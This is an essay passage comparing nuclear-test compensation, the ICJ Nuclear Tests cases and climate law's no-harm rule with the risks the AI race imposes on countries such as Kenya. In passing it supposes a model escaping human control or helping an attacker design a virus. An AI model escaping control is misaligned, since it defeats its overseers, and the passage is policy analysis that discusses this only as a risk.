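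Helping victims without first settling who is to blame would also suit AI-assisted attacks that nobody can trace, but the treaty's membership raises a concern about who would pay. If the United States and China stayed out of a similar fund for AI, its members would be insuring one another against dangers that others had created.

### Letting the tester keep the evidence

The countries that tested nuclear weapons also measured the effects. In French Polynesia, military doctors bound by secrecy dominated health care until 1984, and there was no cancer register until 1988. In 1971, the United States stopped a Japanese medical team from reaching Rongelap to help people exposed to the fallout. Many of the gaps in the evidence are now permanent, and they make it harder for victims to prove their exposure when they have to.

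AI companies are in a similar position. They test their own models, keep the records of how people use them, and may be the first to know that someone has stolen one. A hospital that wanted to show that a particular model had helped an attacker would need those records. The company could offer its own version of France's "negligible risk" defence and argue that the attacker could have found the same instructions in a textbook. Sometimes that would be true, but the company would hold most of the evidence needed to check.

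Settling both problems before anybody is hurt would help. An independent body could keep sealed copies of test results and usage records, out of the developer's reach, and open them after an accident. The rules could also reverse the burden of proof. If a developer's own tests had shown that its model could carry out a certain kind of attack, and such an attack happened while the model was in circulation, the developer would have to pay unless it proved that the model played no part.

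With a presumption like this, the tribunal very probably compensated some people whose illness had nothing to do with the tests. American government scientists have estimated that the tests would cause between 170 and 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese, but by 2006 the tribunal had made awards for illness to 1,999 people. Part of the difference arises because the tribunal's list included conditions other than cancer, and the estimates may also be too low. The French scheme made the opposite mistake in its early years and refused almost everyone. Since no rule can avoid both errors, it seems fairer for uncertainty to count against those who chose to run the risk and controlled the measurements.

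### Caps and waivers

The $150 million fund was too small partly because the two governments fixed its size before the tribunal had assessed any damage. The tribunal could decide what the islanders deserved but could not make anyone pay it. An AI compensation fund could fail in the same way, since nobody knows how large the claims would be. Even a large levy on developers might fall far short after a severe attack. The fund's tribunal would need the power to demand further contributions, up to whatever the developers and their governments could afford.

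The 177 Agreement also suggests a kind of bargain that exposed states should avoid. Suppose Washington offered Kenya cheap access to advanced chips and models if it gave up all claims, past, present and future, arising from American AI. Kenya is an independent country, so the argument from the Chagos opinion would not apply. But its government could be too dependent on American technology to refuse, and it would know much less than Washington about the danger. A fairer agreement would let Kenya keep its claims for harm from any risk that the American side knew about and concealed. It would also let a neutral arbitrator decide whether circumstances had changed enough to reopen the settlement, instead of leaving the decision to the legislature that would have to fund any further compensation.

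Better drafting might not have been enough for the Marshallese. Congress has repeatedly improved the compensation scheme for Americans. It added eligible places and diseases in 2000, and in 2025 it revived the lapsed scheme and raised the payment to $100,000. Those claimants elect members of Congress, whereas the Marshallese have been waiting since 2000 for Congress to act on their petition. This suggests that compensation is a poor substitute for having a say, because people with no influence over the payer cannot make it keep paying. Kenyans would be in the same position as the Marshallese.

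### Where the comparison is weakest

The Marshallese had a stronger claim on the United States than Kenyans do, because Washington governed them and had accepted a legal duty to protect their health. Even the all-subjected principle, which leaves Kenya out, would have given them a say. Kenya, however, has its own government, which can refuse a bad settlement and take its complaint to an international court, as the independent states that objected to French fallout did.

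The harm was also more certain. The Americans knew that the people of Bikini would lose the use of their homes, whereas an AI developer may never hurt a single Kenyan. That makes the tests a worse wrong in one respect, but compensation should also have been easier, because the United States had undisputedly exploded the bombs, accepted responsibility and could afford to pay. If compensation fell so far short there, it is unlikely to work better for a cyberattack of unknown origin, let alone for the irreparable losses covered by Hayenhjelm's reparability principle.

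None of the three schemes pays people for exposure alone. A Polynesian who lived through the tests and stayed healthy has no claim under French law, however frightened she was. Ferretti's levy would pay Kenyans because the AI race has put them in danger, and the schemes offer no precedent for that.

The fallout that spread beyond the islands is the closest parallel to the AI race. The 1954 tests alone created radioactive hotspots as far away as Sri Lanka and Mexico City. Makhijani attributes about a quarter of the world's fallout from nuclear testing to the Marshall Islands tests, and so estimates that they will eventually cause roughly 100,000 extra cancer deaths worldwide. This figure is very uncertain because it is a share of a global estimate, not a count of cases. Spread over the 2.7 billion people alive in 1954, it would mean a risk of about 1 in 27,000 each, nearly four times the higher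 of the two limits that Hansson found people most often propose. The true risk per person would be lower because some of the victims had not yet been born.

For the Marshallese, the official estimates imply a far higher individual risk, of one to four extra cancers per hundred people. But if Makhijani is even roughly right, the great majority of the people the tests killed lived somewhere else. Most of them lived in countries that had no part in the nuclear race, and nobody can tell their cancers from those that would have happened anyway. The 177 Agreement covered only the Marshall Islands, and nobody ever set up a fund for the victims elsewhere.

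## What the court case over French fallout shows about refusing exposure

One foreign country, Japan, did receive money for Bravo's fallout. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, a few hours after its crew of 23 saw the flash. They came home with burns, and the radio operator died that September. Harold Stassen (1954), in *Special Compensatory Relief and Rehabilitation Assistance for Japan*, told the US president that the United States had offered to compensate Japan without admitting liability. In January 1955 the United States paid $2 million. Three-quarters went to the tuna industry, and each member of the boat's crew received about $5,500.

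American diplomats were as careful about the wording as about the sum. In April, John Allison (1954), the ambassador in Tokyo, advised that a lump sum would avoid setting a precedent for indirect losses that might create continuing liability "in Japan and elsewhere". Allison reported that in December a Japanese official said informally that his ministry considered the United States legally liable but did not want to press the issue. The official asked the Americans to drop the phrase "act of grace". The final note still offered the money *ex gratia*, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan received compensation, but the two governments never settled whether a state that tests bombs owes anything to the foreigners it injures.

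### Protests from India and Africa

On 2 April 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed halting test explosions under a "standstill agreement", without waiting for a deal on disarmament. He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the bombs' effects, and he urged countries that did not make the weapons to speak out as well. His statement is printed in the House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954).

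Nehru was claiming a right to be heard, not a veto. India conceded in its covering letter, in the UN Disarmament Commission's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954), that only "the Powers principally concerned" could solve the problem. Even so, the commission voted ten to one against a Soviet proposal to seat India, China and Czechoslovakia on its negotiating sub-committee. It printed India's proposal as an annex to its report.

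African governments went further in opposing France's nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara. The UN General Assembly asked France in 1959 not to test there, but France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Ghana froze French assets, and Nigeria expelled the French ambassador after the third test. France held one more open-air test in 1961, then moved its Saharan tests underground and later transferred the programme to Polynesia. John Teariki, who represented Polynesia in the French parliament, said in 1966 that France had reserved its fallout "first for Africans, and now us" (quoted in Schoenberger, 2024, *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence*).

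### The right to decide on exposure

France tested bombs in the atmosphere over the Pacific in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, is about 6,000 kilometres from Australia, but fallout reached Australia, New Zealand, Fiji and several other island countries. Before the tests began, President Charles de Gaulle assured worried Latin American leaders that even the people of Polynesia would run no risk. In early 1973 France refused to tell Australia when it would hold the next tests or how large they would be. That May, Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice.

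Australia made three claims, which the International Court of Justice set out in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973):

- Australians, like all other peoples, had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by any country.
- Fallout that landed in Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people "shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources".
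- Fallout at sea, and interference with ships and aircraft there, infringed the freedom of the high seas.

The second claim asserts the *right to decide on exposure*. Australia objected to France making that decision, so it did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill. According to Schoenberger, Australia held that imposing even a minimal risk on another country's people was unlawful. It also argued that fear of the fallout was itself an injury.

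Australia's claim resembles a complaint of trespass. A stranger who walks through your garden without permission wrongs you even if he does no damage. Australia therefore did not need to settle whether a risk is itself a harm, which philosophers dispute. It asserted only a narrow veto, under which France could keep its bombs and go on testing them as long as no fallout landed in Australia.

### France's reply

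France did not appear in court, saying that the court plainly had no jurisdiction because France had excluded disputes about its national defence in 1966. It had already answered the substance of the complaint in a diplomatic note in February 1973. Australia's own radiation advisers had concluded in their reports from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. France argued that it had broken no rule without proven damage, and that if the law set a limit on atomic pollution, Australia should say what the limit was.

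A French delegate at the United Nations asked why governments worried about fallout did not also evacuate their mountains, ban X-rays and aircraft, and demolish every building over ten storeys, since all of these expose people to some radiation. This is the problem of paralysis again. Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, replied in court that societies had accepted the radiation from X-rays and high buildings as part of meeting their needs, and that this gave nobody else the right to add more (International Court of Justice, 1974).

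Murphy's answer is a good response to the delegate's examples. Australians who have an X-ray get a diagnosis in return for the radiation, and their government can regulate the machines. They got nothing from French fallout and had no control over it. But Australians had not specifically accepted smoke from foreign power stations either, and a rule against every unwanted particle would shut down most of the world's industry. The right to decide on exposure therefore needs a limit. Hansson's rule offers one, since countries that all burn fuel impose roughly similar risks on each other, whereas Australia was not sending fallout to France.

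Judge Louis Ignacio-Pinto of Dahomey (now Benin) opposed all nuclear tests, but his *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto* (1973) defended France's legal position. He agreed that Australia ran a "considerable risk", but argued that France was also exercising sovereignty over its own territory, and he knew of no rule that ranked Australia's sovereignty above France's. In his view, a state could do as it thought fit on its own territory, but owed reparation if it caused clearly established damage. If risk alone were enough for a claim, he argued, any state could intervene in another's affairs before any damage occurred. Another judge, André Gros, accused Australia of double standards because it had supported earlier British and American tests.

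Ignacio-Pinto's opinion is the closest legal equivalent of the view that a state in the AI race needs no one else's permission. But his comparison of the two countries' rights is doubtful, because the fallout did not stay on French territory. Two countries can both have full control of their own territory only if neither drops dangerous material on the other's.

Waiting for proof of damage would also leave most victims of fallout without compensation. Suppose the tests gave each of Australia's 13 million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. About 13 people would die, but no doctor could distinguish them from the many Australians who die of cancer anyway, so France would never have to pay for any of their deaths.

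### An order that France ignored

On 22 June 1973, by eight votes to six, the court made an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. New Zealand obtained a similar order the same day. Such an order preserves each side's rights until the final judgment, so the standard of proof is low. Australia had to show that the court plausibly had jurisdiction and that waiting might cause irreparable harm. The court noted that the evidence, including UN reports on radiation, did "not exclude the possibility" of such harm from the fallout.

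The order covered only the fallout that landed in Australia. The court saw no need to protect the general right to be free from nuclear tests, or the freedom of the seas, while the case was pending. It also said the order did not prejudge the case. Schoenberger reads the order as endorsing a sovereign right to keep radioactive particles out. That goes too far, because the court was protecting a right Australia claimed, in case the claim turned out to be valid.

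France exploded another bomb a month later, the first of five that summer. By 10 August Australian instruments had detected fallout from it. Australia protested on 24 August, and France held two more tests before the end of the month. In January 1974 France withdrew from the 1928 treaty that was Australia's main basis for claiming the court had jurisdiction. Britain withdrew from the same treaty a few weeks later. France then held another series of atmospheric tests between June and September.

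### What the court never decided

In 1974, French leaders said publicly that they were about to move their tests underground. The new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told a press conference in July that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. Murphy told the Australian Senate that a later statement by the French foreign minister fell far short of a commitment.

The International Court of Justice disagreed in its judgment of 20 December 1974. It held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts or replies to it. The court found that France had done so. It reasoned that Australia's real aim had always been to end the tests, and found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer has any object". The interim order lapsed at the same time.

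Four of the six judges in the minority objected together that Australia had also asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful. The majority treated this as an argument for stopping the tests rather than a separate request. As a result, the court left all of these questions open:

- whether it had jurisdiction, and whether Australia had a legal interest that entitled it to sue;
- whether international law prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere;
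- whether fallout violates a country's sovereignty when nobody can prove that it has done harm;
- whether the French doses were as negligible as France said;
- whether fallout on the high seas was unlawful;
- whether France owed compensation for earlier fallout, which Australia had not requested.

Sture Petrén of Sweden, one of the judges, thought that no customary rule yet prohibited the tests. Customary law grows out of what states do because they believe the law requires it, and the nuclear powers had plainly not believed that it forbade testing. China, for example, had recently exploded a large bomb in the atmosphere. Petrén also observed that the many countries receiving fallout had not, in general, told the testing states that they were breaking the law. He did not consider votes for General Assembly resolutions a substitute for such protests. By his reasoning, a Kenyan government building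 a legal case against dangerous AI training should write to Washington and Beijing and name the rule it thought they were breaking, as well as supporting UN resolutions.

The 1974 judgment allowed Australia to return to the court if something undermined the judgment's basis, and New Zealand's judgment had a matching clause. New Zealand used it in 1995, after President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume underground tests. Weeramantry (1995) explained in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry* that New Zealand could not start a new case because of the steps France had taken since 1973. The University of Melbourne's *Nuclear Testing and International Law* reports that other Pacific states tried to join the proceedings.

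The court dismissed New Zealand's request by twelve votes to three. It held that its earlier judgment had concerned atmospheric tests, whereas the tests New Zealand was now challenging were underground. It therefore never ruled on whether the explosions might crack the atoll and release radioactive material into the sea. Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenters, would have applied newer principles of environmental law, including precaution and the duty to assess the likely damage before testing.

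Human rights complaints from people in Polynesia also failed that year. Nineteen residents complained to the European Commission of Human Rights that the new tests threatened their lives and had already caused them anguish. The commission replied that invoking the risks of nuclear power was not enough to make them victims, because "many human activities generate risks". A UN committee rejected a similar complaint because the applicants could not show a real and imminent violation.

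### What ended the tests in the open air

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in the atmosphere a decade before the court's judgment. From late 1958 they kept an informal halt of the kind Nehru had proposed, until the Soviet Union broke it in 1961. In 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, without requiring proof that the debris injured anyone. The treaty therefore gave its members much of what Australia later demanded from France, which had refused to join.

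Public fear of fallout helped bring about the treaty, especially after researchers found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both superpowers into looking for agreements. But both gave up little by signing it. They had just completed large series of atmospheric tests and could keep testing underground, and the United States held about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. A ban would also make it harder for more countries to develop advanced bombs. The treaty lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Ignacio-Pinto thought this made the prohibition "practically ineffective", although none of the three founding members has used the clause.

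Atmospheric tests were also easy to detect. In February 1955 the British MP John Strachey said a halt to testing would be "self-policing", in the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's phrase, because scientists could detect an explosion anywhere in the world (Hansard, 1955). The prime minister, Winston Churchill, refused to support a halt. By 1963 the superpowers had still not agreed on inspections to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so they left underground tests out of the ban.

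France's reasons for ending atmospheric tests are less clear. Schoenberger reports that foreign criticism had begun to weigh on members of the French parliament. Isaac Forster, a Senegalese judge who voted with the majority, saw the move underground as merely "a technical step forward which was due to occur". France's announcement in June 1974 supports his view, since it attributed the change to the stage the weapons programme had reached. But a government under pressure has reason to present a concession as its own plan. Most likely, France moved its tests underground because it had learned how to, and did so sooner because the protests had made atmospheric tests embarrassing.

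The law did little to stop the tests. France ignored the court orders that Australia and New Zealand had won, and held two full series of tests while the cases were pending. The court did rule that a French politician's promise to end atmospheric testing was legally binding, and France never tested in the atmosphere again. China, which no country had sued, continued its atmospheric tests until 1980.

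### How far the parallel reaches

Fallout physically enters a country, and scientists can measure it. Nothing comparable reaches Kenya when an American company trains a dangerous model. The company is like a neighbour who keeps dynamite in his cellar. He endangers the people next door even if the dynamite never explodes and nothing crosses the boundary.

The difference makes it hard for Kenya to use Australia's main claim. Kenya could not complain of a deposit on its territory until a model had escaped or an attack had begun. Before then, it would need a claim closer to Australia's first one, a right to be free from the dangerous activity wherever it takes place. The interim order did not protect that right. A claim based on danger alone is also open to Ignacio-Pinto's objection, because Uganda could use it to stop Kenya from building a nuclear reactor.

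Kenya has a much stronger case than Australia had about the size of the danger. France could cite Australia's own scientists to show that the doses were negligible. A racing state could not make that defence if the forecasters are even roughly right. The median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress implies about a 1 in 200 chance of death for each person, which is thousands of times higher than the illustrative risk from French fallout. But that forecast is a guess, whereas Australia could count radioactive particles.

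The moral part of the right to decide on exposure applies to AI better than the legal part does. People don't sue over the harmless dust that crosses borders every day. Australians objected to radioactive dust because it might be dangerous and because another government had decided that they should live with it. Kenyans can raise both objections to the AI race. But physical entry gives judges a clear criterion that they can apply without estimating the probability of harm. A rule for AI would need a different criterion, such as whether a model had shown in tests that it could help design a biological weapon.

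Australia also had evidence that did not depend on France, because its own instruments detected new fallout within three weeks of an explosion. Kenyan researchers can examine an AI model after its release, but from Nairobi they cannot detect a training run in Texas or find out what a secret model can do. Countries could check a halt to atmospheric tests from their own territory, but a halt to dangerous training would need inspectors or some other way of checking.

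For countries outside the race, the court's ruling on promises may be the most useful part of the case. Suppose an American president announced that no company in the United States would train a model above a stated level of ability until independent experts had tested it. If he intended the announcement to be binding, Kenya could treat it as an obligation without having signed anything. The promise would have to be specific, because the court narrowly interprets statements that limit a state's freedom. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is probably too vague, and a company's promise would not bind its government. Leaders can still speak loosely without creating new duties. In 1986 the court ruled that a remark by Mali's president about a border dispute was not binding. Enforcing a promise would be difficult because neither the United States nor China now accepts the court's general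 jurisdiction.

France could also meet Australia's demand without giving up its bomb, because moving its tests underground spared Australians nearly all of the fallout. The closest equivalent for AI would be to train and test dangerous models in sealed facilities and not release them. That would make misuse less likely, but a spy could still steal the model, and a system able to escape human control might get out by itself. A racing state that could build a reliably sealed laboratory and kept the model inside it would have a good answer to Kenya's complaint.

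## What climate change shows about harm with many causes

Australia knew whose fallout it was measuring, but a Kenyan farmer who loses her maize to drought cannot trace the loss to any one power station, because billions of engines and boilers have warmed the climate together. Victims of the AI race could be in either position. Only two states are racing, but perhaps nobody would ever learn whose model had helped an attacker. Governments have argued for more than thirty years about who owes what for climate change. In 2025 the International Court of Justice addressed the question, relying partly on a much older rule about pollution between neighbouring states.

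### From a smelter to a general rule

Under the *no-harm rule* of international law, a state must take due care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. Lawyers usually trace the rule to a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took the complaint to Canada, and the two governments agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the smelter kept running under limits on its emissions.

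A country that fears a future disaster cannot supply evidence of injury. The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, apply before anyone is hurt. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. The Commission defined that risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and its size, which includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm.

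The AI race seems to fit the second description even on cautious forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's lowest median estimate amounts to about 520,000 expected deaths outside the racing states by 2030. A government could not defend itself by saying it had thought its laboratories were safe, because the Commission judges a risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known.

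The state owes *due diligence*, which means it must make its best efforts to prevent harm but need not guarantee that nothing goes wrong. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state owes. Weak domestic law does not excuse a state from this duty. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs, but in 1872 the arbitrators ruled that a neutral state had to amend its laws if they were too weak. The United States won that case, so it would be badly placed to argue now that American law gave it no power over OpenAI.

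The 2001 articles fit AI imperfectly because they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences. The Commission wanted to leave out the foreign effects of economic and social policy, so Kenyan call-centre workers who lost their jobs to AI could not rely on them. In the Commission's own example, a weapons stockpile falls under the articles because it might blow up by accident, but not because somebody might use the weapons in a war. By the same reasoning, a model that escaped human control would resemble the accidental explosion, and a model that a terrorist used to design a virus would resemble the weapons used in war. A racing state could still object that the activity itself must have a physical quality. A data centre has one, but its heat and electricity are not what makes a powerful model dangerous.

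### Duties to assess, warn and consult

If the United States applied the articles, a company planning a training run in Texas could not start without the government's authorisation, which would be based on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the government found a significant risk, it would have to notify the countries likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It would then have to wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. Any of those countries could ask for consultations on how to prevent the harm. If the talks failed, the United States could go ahead, but it would still have to take the other countries' interests into account.

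The Commission deliberately gave the exposed countries a say but no veto, though that say might include some power to delay. If Kenya had received no warning but had good reason to fear a project, it could present its evidence and ask for consultations. During the consultations, the United States would have to take feasible steps to reduce the risk if Kenya asked. Kenya could also ask it to suspend the work for a reasonable period, but the United States would have to do so only "where appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of room to refuse.

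A state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security, but it must tell other states as much as it can. The Commission suggests giving them a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. Kenya could therefore learn that a model was unusually good at designing viruses without seeing the test results. Another article would help Kenyan victims who sued in America, because it forbids states from discriminating by nationality or place of injury in access to their courts.

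The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them in 2015. Some of their content binds states anyway, as customary law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that might seriously harm a neighbour. The six-month wait has much less support in practice.

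### The climate opinion of 2025

The no-harm rule grew out of disputes between one polluter and one victim, and it was unclear whether it could work with nearly 200 polluters. Law students at the University of the South Pacific were the first to seek an answer, and their campaign won the support of more than 130 states, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. Vanuatu, a Pacific island country, led the effort at the United Nations. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The judges replied on 23 July 2025, and UNRIC's *Climate* notes that they were unanimous.

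The court held that the no-harm rule applies to climate change and that the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, as Völkerrechtsblog explains. Several governments had argued that the rule did not apply, because the harm is global and builds up from many sources. The court also rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties should take precedence in defining their obligations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025).

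The standard of care is due diligence, which Verfassungsblog describes as objective and stringent in climate matters. A government cannot meet it just by sincerely believing that it has done enough. Its duty depends on the science, international standards and its own capabilities, so a rich country must do more than a poor one. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) also lists precaution among the guides to the standard. Countries outside the climate treaties have to show that their policies meet the due diligence standard. The United States has been outside the Paris Agreement, and so in that position, since January 2026.

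States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* points out. A country can therefore object to a breach without showing that it has suffered more than others. The court had left open a similar question about Australia's right to sue in the Nuclear Tests cases.

The court treated private companies much as the Trail tribunal had. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate an oil company with due care, but not automatically for what the company does. The court said a state might be in breach if it licenses fossil fuel exploration or subsidises fossil fuel production. It also held that an injured country may pursue one responsible state without suing all the others, since each is responsible for its own breach.

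Reparation is harder to get. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report that countries harmed by climate change may be entitled to it, but they must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the injury, a condition China Daily also emphasised. The court asked separately how far climate change caused the event and how far a particular state caused the damage. Suppose a drought costs Kenya $1 billion, scientists attribute half of the loss to warming, and one state's unlawful emissions account for 2% of that warming. Simple multiplication would put that state's share at $10 million. The court did not prescribe this formula, and a claimant would have to separate the state's unlawful emissions from its lawful ones. But dividing the damage according to each state's contribution is at least possible, because each tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same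 effect wherever it comes from.

### What states have done with the opinion

The opinion is not binding, and Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly to win political support for it. Its draft resolution of February 2026 demanded full compensation (PINA, *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation*, 2026). The United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the text (Internazionale, *Obbligati ad agire*, 2026). After long discussion and several proposed amendments, the Assembly adopted a resolution on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it (UN report carried by allAfrica, 2026). Firmin (2026), in *UN Climate Resolution*, calls the vote a vital commitment, while Internazionale expects no immediate practical effect.

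National courts may make more use of the opinion than governments do. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will offer a reference point for future lawsuits, and judges have already cited the opinion. In one such case, about Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule, a court found that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the inhabitants from climate change. The ruling is more encouraging for people who sue their own government than for Kenyans, who would be suing a foreign one.

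Vanuatu has since tried to bring the opinion into treaty negotiations. In November it said the opinion must guide COP31, that year's UN climate conference, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026).

### The loss and damage fund

Small island states asked for money long before they went to court. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, that industrialised countries pay into an international insurance pool for the victims of rising seas. Each country's contribution would have depended on its income and emissions. Other governments did not adopt the plan. Diplomats later used the phrase *loss and damage* for harm that countries can no longer avoid by cutting emissions or adapting.

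Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund in November 2022, at a climate conference in Egypt a few months after floods covered large parts of Pakistan. Vanuatu had made its proposal 31 years earlier, and the average sea level had risen by about ten centimetres since then. The fund began taking pledges in Dubai a year after the agreement. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on its board, which gives them more influence over compensation than victims usually have.

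The fund has very little money compared with the need. By late 2025 countries had pledged about $800 million and paid in roughly half. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino have estimated that unavoided climate damage in developing countries could cost $290–580 billion a year by 2030. At the lower figure, all the pledges would cover about one day of damage. The fund opened its first call for requests, worth $250 million, in November 2025, three years after governments agreed to create it. It planned to approve projects the following year and had financed none by the end of 2025.

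Contributions to the loss and damage fund are voluntary. The United States pledged $17.5 million, then left the fund's board in 2025. China, which is classed as a developing country under the climate treaties, has no obligation to pay. The governments that adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 also declared that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Rich countries insisted on this wording and put a similar disclaimer into the decision that set up the fund.

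The disclaimer prevents the island states from using the article as a source of liability, but it does not cancel liability that arises under other rules. Several Pacific countries, including Nauru and Tuvalu, formally said so when they joined the agreement, and the court's refusal to let the climate treaties displace the rest of international law supports their position. The Marshallese settlement with the United States was much worse in this respect, because it waived all claims. If Kenya ever had to accept one of these two kinds of clause to get an AI fund, it should choose the disclaimer.

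The fund could pay a village for a lost harvest without establishing whose emissions caused the loss. But a similar fund for AI, if it relied on voluntary contributions, would give a careless developer no reason to become more careful. Its size would also depend on what governments felt able to give, not on how much harm they caused.

### A duty to regulate AI

In most of these cases the victims could point to harm that was already happening. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must act on the danger of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about whether it exists. They rely on the *precautionary principle*, which forbids governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Vanuatu's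 UN ambassador had defended the principle a year earlier, saying that small islands could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." The evidence on climate change was weaker then than it is now.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it can oblige states to act. In 2011 an international tribunal held that states sponsoring companies that mine the deep seabed must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks", and that ignoring them would breach the states' duty of due diligence.

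The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the right to life as requiring states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous industrial sites. In one case cited by Druzin and colleagues, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people living beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier, and the court held Turkey responsible for failing to act.

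Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must license and supervise dangerous AI work, whoever carries it out, and must investigate and provide remedies if it kills people. They would extend this duty to foreigners because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for harm abroad that originates on its territory. They also want developers to have to prove their products safe before selling them. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support, and the court in the pulp mills case refused to read it into the treaty at issue.

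Some of the precedents are weaker than the argument needs. Druzin and colleagues argue that a threat need not be imminent, citing a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders whose homes might become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee considered that threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. It upheld the complaint on other grounds. As long as an AI catastrophe seemed years away, a government could likewise argue that it still had time to protect people.

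Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a general rule of international law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative ruling that it was. Kenya could avoid this dispute by following the climate opinion, in which the court treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires. Kenya would then not have to prove that precaution is a binding rule in its own right. It could argue that a careful government does not wait for certainty before guarding against a possible catastrophe.

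### Four objections

Critics first object that the science is unsettled. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about its danger, and he would delay regulation until more is known. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration asks for *cost-effective* measures, meaning those that reduce a danger at the lowest cost, and does not require a full cost-benefit analysis. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

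This answer works better for some measures than for others. Assessing a model and warning other governments take few resources, so a plausible danger is enough to justify them. Stopping development for years might lead to many deaths if Bostrom is right about the diseases AI could cure. Precaution cannot settle whether to stop, because either choice may cause irreversible losses. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, so their argument supports a duty to do something but not any particular limit.

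A second difficulty is that nobody has agreed how careful a government must be about AI. In the climate case, the judges could use the treaty goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and the reports of the UN's climate science panel, which they called the best available science. AI has no such agreed limit, and the UN's AI panel published its first preliminary report only in July 2026, so a judge would struggle to decide whether a 1% chance of catastrophe was too high.

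A judge could more easily decide whether a government had followed a careful procedure. The 2001 articles call for authorisation, assessment and notification before any hazardous activity, whatever level of risk the parties consider acceptable. If the articles apply to AI, the voluntary early access in the American order of June 2026 falls short of them, because under the articles a government has to give permission before the work begins.

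The objection that private companies are doing the racing has the least force, because the state's fault lies in its own failure to regulate them. This holds even though human rights law does not bind companies directly, as Druzin and colleagues admit. The United States did not train any of OpenAI's models, just as Canada did not own the smelter at Trail, but each state failed to regulate the company involved.

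Kenya's greatest legal problem is finding a court. Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because it already has tribunals that hear complaints, but those tribunals have little power over the racing states. The United States has joined the main treaty on civil and political rights but does not allow individuals to complain to the treaty's committee, and China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Precaution would be more useful to Kenya as a defence. If Kenya restricted imports of an American model and the United States called this an unfair trade barrier, Kenya could cite the uncertain danger, though the restriction would not make the laboratory that built the model any safer.

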